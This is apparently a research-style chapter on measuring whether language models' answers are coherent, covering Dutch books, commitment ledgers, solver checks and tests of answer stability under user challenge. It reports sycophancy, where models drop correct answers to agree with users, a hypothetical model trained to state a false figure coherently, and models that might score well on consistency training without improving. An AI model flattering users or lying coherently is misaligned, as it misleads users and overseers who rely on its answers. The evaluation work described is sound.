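The conjunction rule is less obvious than the others. Let A be "The poverty rate will be higher in 2030 than in 2020", with a probability of 0.7, and let B be "Unemployment will be above 5 percent in 2030", with a probability of 0.6. P(A and B) can't exceed the probability of B alone, so it is at most 0.6. It must also be at least 0.3, because the two probabilities add up to 1.3 and the probability that at least one of the claims is true can't exceed 1. Any answer from 0.3 to 0.6 is coherent. The answer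 would be 0.42 if A and B were independent, but an examiner who marks 0.5 as an error for that reason is assuming independence, which the rules don't require.

### Incoherence as a sure loss

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.70 in one conversation and not-A a probability of 0.45 in another. We can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the proposition is true. Someone who bought both tickets would pay 1.15. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they would get back 1 and lose 0.15 whether or not A is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the two prices added up to less than 1, they would lose by selling both tickets instead.

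Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is open to a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution fits all of it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposed using this theorem to test language models. A program can search for the set of bets against a model's answers that has the largest guaranteed profit, which checks every consequence of the probability rules for those questions at once. The profit is only a measure of how badly the answers fit together, so it doesn't matter that a language model has no use for money.

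The profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. In the example, it is 0.15 on two tickets, or 0.075 per ticket. Lowering each answer by 0.075 gives 0.625 and 0.375, which add up to 1, and no smaller adjustment would make the answers coherent. For any set of questions, the profit per unit staked equals the most that any single answer has to move to reach the nearest coherent set.

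### Early results

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a way to find mistakes in systems whose answers people cannot verify. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can say which. One system the researchers tested, Leela Chess Zero, plays chess better than any human, yet it sometimes gave very different evaluations of the same position after they rotated or mirrored the board.

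They also put forecasting questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. These included 175 questions paired with their negations, 104 with three paraphrases each, and 50 about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest by a given year. Another 51 sets of questions tested Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if its score exceeded 0.2.

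| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-directional quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better except on Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complex checks may keep exposing failures as models improve. But part of the gap comes from the scoring. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation. For a question and its negation, the two probabilities have to add up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8.

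When the researchers asked exactly the same question four times, random variation in the model's replies accounted for less than 20 percent of the strong violations they had found with paraphrases. Any examiner can copy this control, and needs it to distinguish the effect of rewording from random variation.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules and automated it. They had a language model write the related questions, then used further model checks to remove sets that lacked the intended logical structure. Their form of the betting measure penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. If a model gives a question and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the total is 0.1 too high, and if it gives them 0.89 and 0.01, the total is 0.1 too low. The second pair scores more than five times as badly because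 0.01 expresses near certainty. The researchers counted a set as a failure if it scored at least as badly as 0.5 and 0.6.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, failed 58 percent of the negation checks and 56 percent of the paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting websites. It failed only 24 percent of the conjunction checks. The conjunction rule allows a range of answers while the negation rule allows only one, so the lower failure rate does not mean the model understood conjunctions better than negations.

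### Current models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They combined four basic ranges into 14 events and asked about each event in a separate conversation. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave two adjacent ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167.

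The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its average guaranteed profit was 0.002 per unit staked, so changing each answer by about 0.2 percentage points would typically have made the set coherent. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average of 0.199, which corresponds to a change of about 20 percentage points. The newest and most capable models all fell between these two. An examiner therefore cannot assume that a current model's separate answers will be consistent, or that they will badly contradict one another.

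The best result also depended on easy conditions. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when they asked about two stocks or several days and included questions linking them. Adding irrelevant notes from the user also made it less coherent, even a note saying that he had drunk coffee that morning. Some of these notes increased the incoherence about tenfold. In one of the most harmful, the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but guessed a probability of around 70 percent. The same note accompanied questions about an event and about its negation, so a model that treats the guess as weak evidence and moves towards 70 percent both times ends up with probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent.

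Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical on all five runs. Its answers were stable but did not fit together. Asking all 14 questions at once removed nearly all of the incoherence, much as Filbry and colleagues found with their single conversations.

### Choosing the most coherent set

When answers conflict, the examiner wants to know which one to reject. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built a system that makes this choice automatically. They asked Macaw, a question-answering model, yes-or-no questions about animals and plants and stored each answer with the model's confidence in it. They also supplied weighted rules, such as "If X is a dog, X has a tail". They then used a constraint solver, a program that searches for the best assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of statements, to determine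 which answers to reverse.

The solver looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. Reversing an answer adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it times a constant, and breaking a rule adds a penalty equal to the rule's weight. Suppose the constant is 1 and the model gives the answers that a pine is a plant (confidence 0.9), a tree (0.8) and a vertebrate (0.6). The rules are that trees are plants and that no plant is a vertebrate, each with a weight of 1. Keeping all three answers breaks the second rule, for a penalty of 1. Reversing "plant" adds 0.9 and breaks the first rule, for a total of 1.9. Reversing "vertebrate" adds only 0.6 and breaks no rule, so the solver reverses that answer. The real model did classify a pine as a vertebrate, and the solver corrected it for this kind of reason.

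The solver's corrections raised the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied from 72.5 to 96 percent. Accuracy, measured by F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. The model had tended to answer "yes" to almost any question, including whether a poodle is a bathroom, and rules about which claims exclude each other are good at catching that kind of error.

The solver can also make a right answer wrong. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules linked these properties to cats, and together they outweighed the correct answer. The most coherent set of answers therefore depends on the rules and weights that people choose. That set is useful to someone who wants better answers from the whole system, but an examiner who wants to know what the model believes should keep the original answers,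 because the model did not give the reversed ones.

### What a failure shows

An inconsistency can mean that the model has no single belief about the matter. It may work out a new answer in each conversation, with nothing to make the answers agree. An inconsistency can also mean that the model has a fairly settled view but the wording shifts its answers away from that view, as the irrelevant notes did for GPT-OSS-120B.

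Two answers sometimes conflict because the model interpreted the questions differently, for instance by using the official poverty rate in one conversation and the supplemental rate in the other. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that some may describe different events. The examiner can add the same definition to both questions and ask again. If the conflict disappears, differing interpretations probably caused it. The examiner should also keep the instructions the same throughout. Andrews recommends testing coherence within one fixed role, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same probabilities when asked to play a weather forecaster as when asked to play a novelist.

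A model may also fail a consistency check because of how the examiner measures belief. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a failure shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the measure misreports them, or both. They gave a version of the Qwen model questions such as "In which country was the author of *Things Fall Apart* born?", along with an easier version that names the author. A coherent model should not be more confident on the harder question than on the easier one. Qwen was more confident on the harder question in 31 percent of cases when they measured confidence by how often sampled replies agreed, but in only 4.9 percent when they asked the model to state its confidence.

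Some of the 31 percent must be chance, because a share based on 16 replies has a standard error of up to 12.5 points. But the low figure for stated confidence is not good evidence of coherence, because the model claimed to be almost certain of nearly everything, which left little room for one question to score above another. Matta and colleagues suggest first testing whether a measure gives the same result for different wordings of one question. If it does and the answers still break the rules, the beliefs themselves are more likely to be incoherent. Their own sampling measure failed this test because rewording a question changed the result by 16 percentage points on average.

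### What a pass shows

A model that answers at random, or that follows whatever each question seems to suggest, will fail a large and varied set of checks, so passing them rules out both possibilities. Passing also has some connection with accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models, although some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training. Paleka and colleagues found a correlation with forecasting accuracy as high as 0.92 for the rule on conditional probabilities, but close to zero for some other rules. They note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so neither need cause the other.

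A system can pass a small set of checks without believing anything in particular. A forecaster that answers "50 percent" to every question satisfies the paraphrase, negation and conjunction rules. It fails when asked how likely each of three candidates is to win the same office, because its probabilities add up to 150 percent.

A coherent falsehood can pass even a large set of consistency checks. If the model trained to answer "9 percent" works out every related answer from that figure, it will answer that the poverty rate was above 5 percent but not above 10 percent, and that about 30 million of some 330 million Americans were poor. Comparing these answers won't reveal that the model's activations encode 11.4 percent. Fluri and colleagues hoped that consistency checks might help to detect lies, on the assumption that consistency is easier for someone who is telling the truth. That assumption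 is more plausible for remote implications of the false claim. A model trained only to misstate the rate might still give the number of poor people as about 38 million, so an examiner who suspects a lie should ask about consequences that a developer is unlikely to have considered.

Fiction can be coherent in the same way. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play invented patients, students and chat partners, and rewarded them when an automatic judge found their statements consistent. This reduced inconsistency by more than 55 percent. The judge assessed statements within a conversation, but the example also applies to separate conversations that begin with the same character description. If a model playing a patient always reports the same fear of crowds, that is no evidence that the model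 itself has this fear.

A good consistency score is harder to interpret once developers train for consistency. BeliefBank is an extreme example because its answers became far more consistent without any change to the model. Improvements can also be narrow. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, strong negation violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules and found no reliable improvement on other rules or in accuracy. They warn that a model trained on consistency scores could learn to score well without forecasting any better.

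What the training rewards also matters. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) distinguishes rewarding a model when its repeated answers agree from rewarding it when its probabilities for related propositions fit together. The first kind of reward could make a model say "9 percent" every time without affecting what it says about the number of poor people. The second would push the model to make the two answers consistent, but it could do so by changing either one. Researchers have also used consistency to look for truth directions in a model's activations, and coherent falsehoods cause a similar difficulty there. For conversational tests, the best protection is to write checks that the developers have not trained on, including some that use kinds of rule absent from the training.

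## Recording commitments within one dialogue

A model's answers in a conversation can contradict each other when taken together, even if any two of them are consistent. To find such a contradiction, the examiner needs a running record of what the model has asserted, conceded and withdrawn. Philosophers who study argument call this record a commitment store.

### What a commitment is

Charles Hamblin introduced commitment stores in *Fallacies* (1970). He described dialogue as a game in which each move, such as making or withdrawing a statement, changes the players' commitments. A commitment is something that others may hold a speaker to, whether or not the speaker believes it. If a barrister tells the court that her client was at home all evening, that claim enters her commitment store, but her unspoken doubts do not. If she later mentions the train he caught at nine that evening, the court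 can ask her to explain. An examiner can therefore record a model's commitments without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They hold that a speaker who asserts a statement has to defend it if asked, while one who concedes it only lets the other side argue from it. They also describe "dark-side" commitments, which guide what a speaker says but don't appear on the public record.

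### Four moves and their effects

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a system for debates between people and language models, using rules that Henry Prakken set out in 2006. Four kinds of move change the record of a speaker's commitments.

| Move | What the speaker does | Change to the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Asserts a statement | Add the statement |
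| Support | Gives a reason for a statement, usually after a challenge | Add the reason |
| Concede | Accepts a statement made by the other party | Add that statement |
| Retract | Withdraws an earlier statement | Remove it |

Asking for the other party's view or for a reason leaves the store unchanged. Retracting a statement is different from denying it. A model that retracts "poverty rose" is no longer committed to a rise, but it isn't committed to a fall either.

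In a debate, each side has a commitment store, and a speaker who concedes the opponent's main claim loses. An examiner isn't trying to win, so only the model's store is needed. The examiner should mark which entries are concessions, because the examiner worded them and some models agree with almost anything.

### A six-turn ledger

Suppose an examiner asks a model how poverty in the United States changed between 2019 and 2020. He keeps the following ledger.

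| Turn | What the model does | Move | Change to the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers that a larger share of Americans were poor in 2020 | Claim | Add A: the share rose |
| 2 | Explains, when asked why, that many people lost their jobs | Support | Add B: many people lost their jobs. A rests on B |
| 3 | Answers, when asked about the government's relief payments, that they left fewer people poor than in 2019 | Claim | Add C: the number of poor people fell |
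| 4 | Declines to predict whether such payments would work in another recession | None | No change |
| 5 | Agrees with the examiner that the population did not shrink | Concede | Add D: the population did not fall |
| 6 | Explains that C was about a different measure of poverty | Retract, then claim | Strike out C. Add C′: the number fell on the supplemental measure |

The number of poor people is the share of people who are poor times the population. If the share rose and the population did not fall, the number must have risen, so A, C and D cannot all be true, although any two of them can be true together. For instance, the share could rise while the number fell if the population shrank enough. An examiner who compared the answers only in pairs would miss the conflict.

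Before turn 6, the examiner has to ask the model about the conflict without suggesting how to settle it. He repeats A, C and D in the model's own words, asks whether all three can be true, and asks what the model would change if not. If he asked "Surely poverty didn't fall?", the model might withdraw C just to agree with him. He can also ask the question in several branches of the dialogue first, to see how often the model gives up each statement.

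In this example the model has a good answer, because it had used "poor" in two senses and had not changed its view. The official poverty rate rose from 10.5 percent to 11.4 percent, but fewer people were poor under the supplemental measure, which, unlike the official one, counts the relief payments.

Other replies would be more worrying. If the model withdrew D, it would be giving up a true and easily checked statement to remove the conflict. If it apologised and withdrew all three statements, the examiner would learn little about what it had meant. He should strike out withdrawn entries instead of erasing them, because the pattern of withdrawals is also evidence. He also shouldn't assume the latest answer is wrong. The conflict appeared at turn 5, but the statement the model accepted there was correct.

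### Labelling the moves automatically

Keeping a ledger by hand is practical for six turns but not for hundreds. Robinson and colleagues automate this with a language model in two steps. The model first labels each sentence as one of the six moves. It uses the two previous turns as context, because "many people lost their jobs" is a claim if the speaker volunteers it and a support if it answers a challenge.

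The program then updates the store using separate requests to the model. For a claim or a reason, the model checks whether the store already contains something similar, and the program adds the sentence if it doesn't. For a concession, the model checks whether the speaker has accepted something in the opponent's store. For a retraction, it checks whether the speaker has withdrawn anything and lists the sentences to delete.

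The labels are often wrong. On 60 test sentences, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium had average F1 scores of about 0.60 to 0.62 across the six moves. Much of the error came from confusing requests for reasons with other questions, which matters little to an examiner, who knows what he asked. But GPT-4o still scored only about 0.75 when Robinson and colleagues left out both kinds of question, so it also mislabelled moves that change the store. They don't separately report how accurately the system updates the store.

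The similarity check can also lose information. A model might classify "fewer people were poor on the supplemental measure" as a near-duplicate of "fewer people were poor" and discard the first statement. The ledger would then lack the distinction that resolves the conflict.

Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates on British politics with this system. Each language model that debated also judged whether it had lost by conceding or retracting its main claim. The researchers acknowledge that some models may be less willing than others to recognise defeat. An examiner can avoid this problem by using a different model to keep the record.

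### Testing the record with a solver

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, use a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once, to look for conflicts between a language model's answers. They give the model a case file, such as the rules for booking meeting rooms, and pose about five related questions. For each question, the model labels a statement as implied by the file, contradicted by it or unknown. The method then has four steps.

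1. A language model translates the answer into a formula. If χ is the statement, "implied" becomes χ and "contradicted" becomes not-χ. "Unknown" adds nothing.
2. The program joins this formula to the case file and all the earlier formulas. The solver checks whether the combination can be true.
3. If it can't, the solver identifies a group of commitments that cannot all hold given the case file.
4. The language model gets two attempts at a repair. It can change its current answer, weaken the formula or withdraw earlier answers from the conflicting group. If both attempts fail, the program changes the current answer to "unknown".

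In symbols, if φ is the case file and ψ₁ to ψₜ are the commitments up to turn t, the solver tests whether

φ ∧ ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ ∧ … ∧ ψₜ

is true under at least one assignment of values. For the poverty ledger, let s be the share of people who are poor and n the population, with subscripts for the year. Statements A, C and D become

s₂₀ > s₁₉,  s₂₀ · n₂₀ < s₁₉ · n₁₉,  n₂₀ ≥ n₁₉.

No positive numbers satisfy all three, so the solver would report a conflict between A, C and D and leave out B. It would find this conflict only because the second formula expresses the number of poor people as share times population. If the translation treated that number as an unrelated quantity, the solver would find no conflict. The formulas also use the same s for both measures of poverty, which produces the apparent conflict that the model explained at turn 6. A translation can therefore hide a real contradiction or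 create a false one.

Salla and colleagues tested the method on 390 case files about timing, rules, incomplete evidence and relations between things. These are their results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| Method | Question sets without a conflict | Correct answers | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 56% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Reason before answering | 60% | 84% | 1.16 |
| Take the majority of 20 answers | 63% | 86% | 2.75 |
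| Check with the solver | 88% | 82% | 1.30 |
| Check and repair | 94% | 85% | 1.55 |

Majority voting gave the most correct answers, but more than a third of the question sets still contained a conflict. Voting settles each question separately, so the winning answers can conflict with each other. Checking and repairing had similar effects on the four other models compared, leaving 88 to 92 percent of their sets free of conflict.

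Part of the improvement is built into the method, since the program removes answers that the model fails to reconcile. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, so the improvement did not come mainly from answering "unknown" more often. As with BeliefBank, an examiner should keep the original answers and therefore stop after the third step. The repair procedure gives priority to earlier answers, so its result depends on the order of the questions. In the poverty ledger, it would first try to change the model's correct answer about the population.

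The translations contain errors as well. Salla and colleagues checked a sample by hand and report that 91 to 95 percent were correct, depending on the subject. Their text mentions 100 cases with eight errors, but their counts by subject add up to 160 with 12 errors. Either way, roughly one translation in 13 was wrong. If each translation has a 93 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, all five in a set will be right only 70 percent of the time. The researchers say the program fell back on "unknown" when a translation failed. That is a cautious choice for a system that answers questions, but it could hide a contradiction from an examiner.

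### Tracking which claims rest on which

When a model withdraws a statement, the examiner also needs to know what else depended on it. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks these dependencies. A language model reads each message and assigns it one or more of eight operations, such as reporting an observation or proposing, undermining or revising a hypothesis. A program then updates a map of the conversation. For each statement, the map records who is committed to it, which other statements it rests on, and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or settled.

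The map supports two checks. To test a new statement, the program finds everything the statement rests on, directly or indirectly, and accepts it only if all of that is still in good standing. To handle a withdrawal, it follows the links the other way. If β is the withdrawn statement, it starts with

X₀ = the statements that rest directly on β,

and repeatedly forms

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ together with every statement that rests on something in Xₖ,

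until it finds nothing new. Suppose the model in the poverty example adds that food banks were busier because a larger share of people were poor. This statement rests on A, which rests on B. If the model withdraws B, the program first finds A and then the statement about food banks. It leaves C alone.

The examiner should ask again about any statement this program flags, because the statement may still be true. Poverty, for example, could have risen even if few people had lost their jobs. The acceptance test is also strict, because it requires every recorded reason to stand. If the model gave two independent reasons for A and withdrew one, A would fail the test even though the other reason might be enough.

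He and colleagues tested the withdrawal check on 64 cases from a set of investigation files with known dependencies. Following the links all the way found exactly the right statements in all 64 cases, while following them only one step did so in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given just the relevant chain of statements, and 61 when given the much longer full record. In this test, the program's main advantage over GPT-4o was giving exact answers quickly and cheaply.

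Building the map from ordinary conversation is harder. The researchers wrote two test conversations, one about engineers diagnosing a fault and one about a team choosing software. Language models assigned exactly the right operations on only 11 to 65 percent of turns, depending on the model and the instructions. They did much better when changes were explicit. On a benchmark that states each change to a set of facts, GPT-4o recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 cases that needed one. An examiner who suspects that a model has abandoned a claim should therefore ask it to say so outright, rather than have software infer this from a hesitant remark.

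He and colleagues also used the map to help models answer questions about long, open-ended conversations. The map helped when a relevant statement had later changed, with models scoring 0.249 using the map and 0.202 using ordinary retrieval of earlier messages. It made little difference when nothing relevant had changed (0.347 with the map and 0.353 with ordinary retrieval).

### A consistent record of a choice that keeps changing

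Even an accurate and consistent ledger may not correspond to anything the model settled on before it spoke. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a version of twenty questions. A model sees ten numbers between 0 and 99, has to choose one secretly, and then answers yes-or-no questions from a second model. In another version, the candidates are ten named things. After each turn, the researchers branch the dialogue and ask the model for the index, from 0 to 9, of the candidate it chose.

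Suppose the candidates include 62 and 88, and the model names 62 in the first branch. In the main game, it then says its number is even and above 50. In the next branch, it names 88. Both numbers fit both answers, so the ledger of the main game contains no contradiction, even though the model named a different number in each branch.

The researchers divided the number of changes by the number of turns. They also had another model judge whether the answers in the main game contradicted one another.

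| Model | Number game: turns with a changed choice | Number game: games with a contradiction | Naming game: turns with a changed choice | Naming game: games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71% | 0% | 33% | 2% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
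| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 54% | 29% | 27% | 7% |

GPT-4o's reported choice changed at least once in every game, yet the judge found no contradiction in any of them. The paper's text gives a range of 17.37 to 100 percent for changed choices, but this fits only the number game; the range across both games is 11.05 to 100 percent. The paper defines its consistency score as the share of games without a violation, but its discussion makes sense only if the figures count games with a violation.

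Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero for GPT-4o, so random sampling does not explain its changes. They couldn't do this for some of the reasoning versions, including Claude's.

They also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on the number game. Training it to keep its reported choice stable reduced the rate of changes from 37 to 14 percent, but every game still contained a contradiction. A different training objective reduced the share of games with a contradiction from 100 to 14 percent but left the rate of changes at 32 percent. Keeping a reported choice stable and giving consistent answers therefore seem to be separate abilities, at least for this model and game.

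Each branch only puts another question to the model, so the answer is another stated belief, although Luo and colleagues describe the branch answers as the model's "internal belief state". They also measured the probabilities that some models assigned to the ten indices, but these are outputs too. The judge looked only at the main game, so some of the choices named in branches may have contradicted the model's earlier answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

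### Whether the model ever chose

Shanahan and colleagues used the game of twenty questions to argue that a dialogue agent makes each answer fit the earlier ones without first choosing an object, which a person would do. Each answer rules out some objects, and all those that fit the answers so far are still possible. When the user gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one that fits, but it may name a different one that also fits if the user regenerates the reply.

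On this view, GPT-4o never had a target, so it is misleading to say that it changed one. It picked a candidate on the spot each time it was asked a branch question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results in the number game fit this view easily, since it named a different candidate after every turn. GPT-4o repeated its previous choice on more than half the turns, but this doesn't show that it remembered choosing, because a model that simply favours one of the remaining candidates would also repeat itself.

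The results could also occur if the model made a real choice and later changed it, or kept its choice and misreported it in the branches. A language model could make a hidden choice if its activations at the start of the conversation encoded a particular candidate and it used that information, through attention, when processing later tokens. Such a choice would resemble one of Walton and Krabbe's dark-side commitments. To find out whether the model had made one, researchers would have to look for the candidate in the activations at the start of the game and test whether altering it there changed the later answers.

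This uncertainty matters most for commitments about the conversation itself, such as a secret choice, a plan or the reason for an earlier answer. The model may have no such choice, plan or reason until it states one. A commitment about the poverty rate is different, because the model learned about poverty in training, before the conversation began.

A model's later answers may come from its earlier answers in the dialogue instead of from what it learned in training. If a model wrongly says at turn 1 that the poverty rate was 9 percent, it may use that figure at turn 4 to work out the number of poor people. The two answers then agree, but they are only one piece of evidence about what the model learned in training. Asking for the number of poor people in a fresh conversation would show whether the agreement came from the dialogue.

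An examiner cannot check a model's secret choice in a fresh conversation, because the choice belongs to the original one. The examiner can instead have the model write its choice in a note that stays in its context but is hidden from the other player. Luo and colleagues report that models' choices shift unless the context contains the target. The examiner can then compare each later answer with the choice the model recorded before the questions began.

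## Challenging the answer

A commitment store records a model's answers, but not how easily the model would change them. To test this, the examiner disputes an answer and checks whether the model keeps it. If the model gives up "11.4 percent" as soon as a user doubts it, the answer fails the stability test. But changing an answer isn't always a fault, since a challenge can also lead a model to correct a mistake.

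### Why "Are you sure?" is a poor test

"Are you sure?" hints that the user disagrees. A model may change its answer because the user's doubt is weak evidence that the answer was wrong, since users are sometimes right, or because it is trying to please the user. The examiner can't tell which reason caused the change. Researchers call the tendency to adopt the user's view sycophancy. It confounds this kind of test because a model may give a new answer while its internal state still matches the old one.

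In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) credit Perez and colleagues (2022) with first describing sycophancy in language models. In their own FlipFlop experiment, Laban's team asked ten models, including GPT-4, classification questions and then challenged each answer. On average, the models changed 46 percent of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. They changed 27 percent of answers after the challenge "Are you sure?" but 57 percent after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

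All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell because about 88 percent of its original answers were right, and it therefore changed more right answers than wrong ones. By these figures, about 28 percent of the answers it changed had been wrong, compared with 12 percent of all its answers, so a change of answer was some evidence of an error.

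He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, repeated a challenge nine times. With "Think again", the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash on mathematics questions fell from 40.7 percent to a low of 30.1 percent. When they merely repeated the question, accuracy varied by less than 3 points. They describe each turn with two probabilities: p, that a right answer becomes wrong, and q, that a wrong answer becomes right. If these stay constant, accuracy approaches

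q / (p + q).

With p = 10 percent and q = 5 percent, accuracy approaches 33 percent from any starting point. A model that starts at 90 percent gets worse and one that starts at 10 percent gets better, though neither has learned anything. On a very hard test, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose about 2 points from near 10 percent, possibly through random switching. An examiner should therefore report p and q separately, along with the change in accuracy.

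### Controlled follow-ups

A better test changes one part of the challenge at a time. The examiner asks about the poverty rate, keeps the model's first answer, and sends a different follow-up in each branch of the conversation.

| Follow-up | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | "Please answer again, briefly." | Whether the answer changes without a hint |
| Agree | "Yes, that's correct. Please answer again." | Whether approval affects it |
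| Dispute without an alternative | "I think that's wrong." | The effect of disagreement alone |
| Supply the correct answer | "I think it was 11.4 percent." | Whether the model gives up an error |
| Supply a wrong answer | "I think it was 9 percent." | Whether the model adopts an error |

Each branch should end with the same request for an answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) adds a control branch that omits the user's challenge and keeps everything else identical. If 20 percent of answers change after a challenge and 8 percent change in the control, the challenge accounts for 12 percentage points of the change.

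An examiner who doesn't know the correct answer can suggest one answer in one branch of the conversation and an incompatible answer in another. If the model accepts both, its acceptance of either is weak evidence of what it believes. The examiner can also place an answer in the text without attributing it to anyone. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that repeated answer text can have as much effect as a majority of speakers, so what looks like deference to a user may be a response to the words themselves.

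### What moved the answers in "Not One Belief"

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates what a user does, such as agreeing or disputing, from any answer the message contains. Earlier studies usually combined the two. Sharma and colleagues, for example, found sycophancy across commercial assistants and traced it partly to human ratings that reward agreement. But when a user disagrees and names another answer, the disagreement and the named answer each influence the assistant.

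In the main experiment, Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions. Its first answers were right on 119 questions and wrong on 81. Tran then continued each conversation with different follow-ups.

| Follow-up | Errors repaired, of 81 | Right answers lost, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 0 | 5 |
| Agree | 2 | 8 |
| Dispute without an alternative | 12 | 71 |
| State the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
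| Dispute and state the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| State a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Dispute and state a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Stating the correct answer accounted for most of the corrections, and adding that the model was wrong corrected only eight more errors. When the user disputed an answer without supplying another, the model lost 71 right answers and seldom corrected a wrong one, so the paper's abstract goes too far in claiming that answers almost never change unless the user supplies one. The model also appeared to lose 15 right answers when the user disputed them and supplied the correct one, but most of these are mistakes by the automatic marker.

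The ask-again message included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong, which could have discouraged corrections. But the model corrected only four errors when the message was just "Again, briefly". Twenty-seven everyday rewordings of the follow-ups gave the same pattern. The model corrected many errors after "I think it's" followed by the correct answer, but few after "I think you might be off".

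A model may accept a correct answer without recognising that it is correct. Qwen2.5-7B switched to the correct answer on 70 percent of the questions it had got wrong when given only that answer, and it gave up 65 percent of its right answers when given only a wrong one. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but the model seems to have accepted wrong answers almost as readily as correct ones. Phi-4, another open model, was more discriminating. In the versions that also disputed its first answer, it accepted the correct answer on 50 of the 200 questions and gave up only eight right answers for wrong ones.

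#### Errors that survive

Tran also tried to fix the 81 errors that remained after asking again. Continuing to ask, up to the fifth turn, fixed two of them, and starting a fresh conversation fixed none. Letting the model abstain fixed none either. It abstained on 94 percent of the errors, but also on 62 percent of the questions it had been getting right. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75 to 95 percent of the errors, depending on the phrasing.

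Getting the same answer in fresh conversations adds little evidence, because Tran's default setting was equivalent to a temperature of zero.

Tran preregistered the methods and success criteria for two replications, which covered four models and 590 persistent errors. No message that didn't contain an answer reached a 15 percent repair rate, the threshold Tran had set for a contrary result, although one of Llama-3-8B's rates did reach 15 percent under a different marking method. Ordinary evidence gave a similar pattern. A retrieved sentence repaired 67 to 76 percent of errors when it contained the correct answer and 2 to 12 percent when it didn't, or up to 16 percent under the other marking method.

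*Not One Belief* is a single-author preprint on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. It tests them on short factual questions, and most of its analyses are exploratory because neither of Tran's original hypotheses was supported. Its result about supplied answers is well replicated within that range, but it doesn't show how a frontier model would respond to a good argument.

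### Four signals of confidence

On the same Qwen2.5-7B conversations, Tran compared verbalised confidence and P(True) with two other signals. One is likelihood, the average probability, on a logarithmic scale, that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. The other is the output of a probe, which Tran fitted to the activations at the first turn to predict whether the first answer was right, then applied unchanged at the second turn. All four signals run from 0 to 1, and the table shows how their averages changed.

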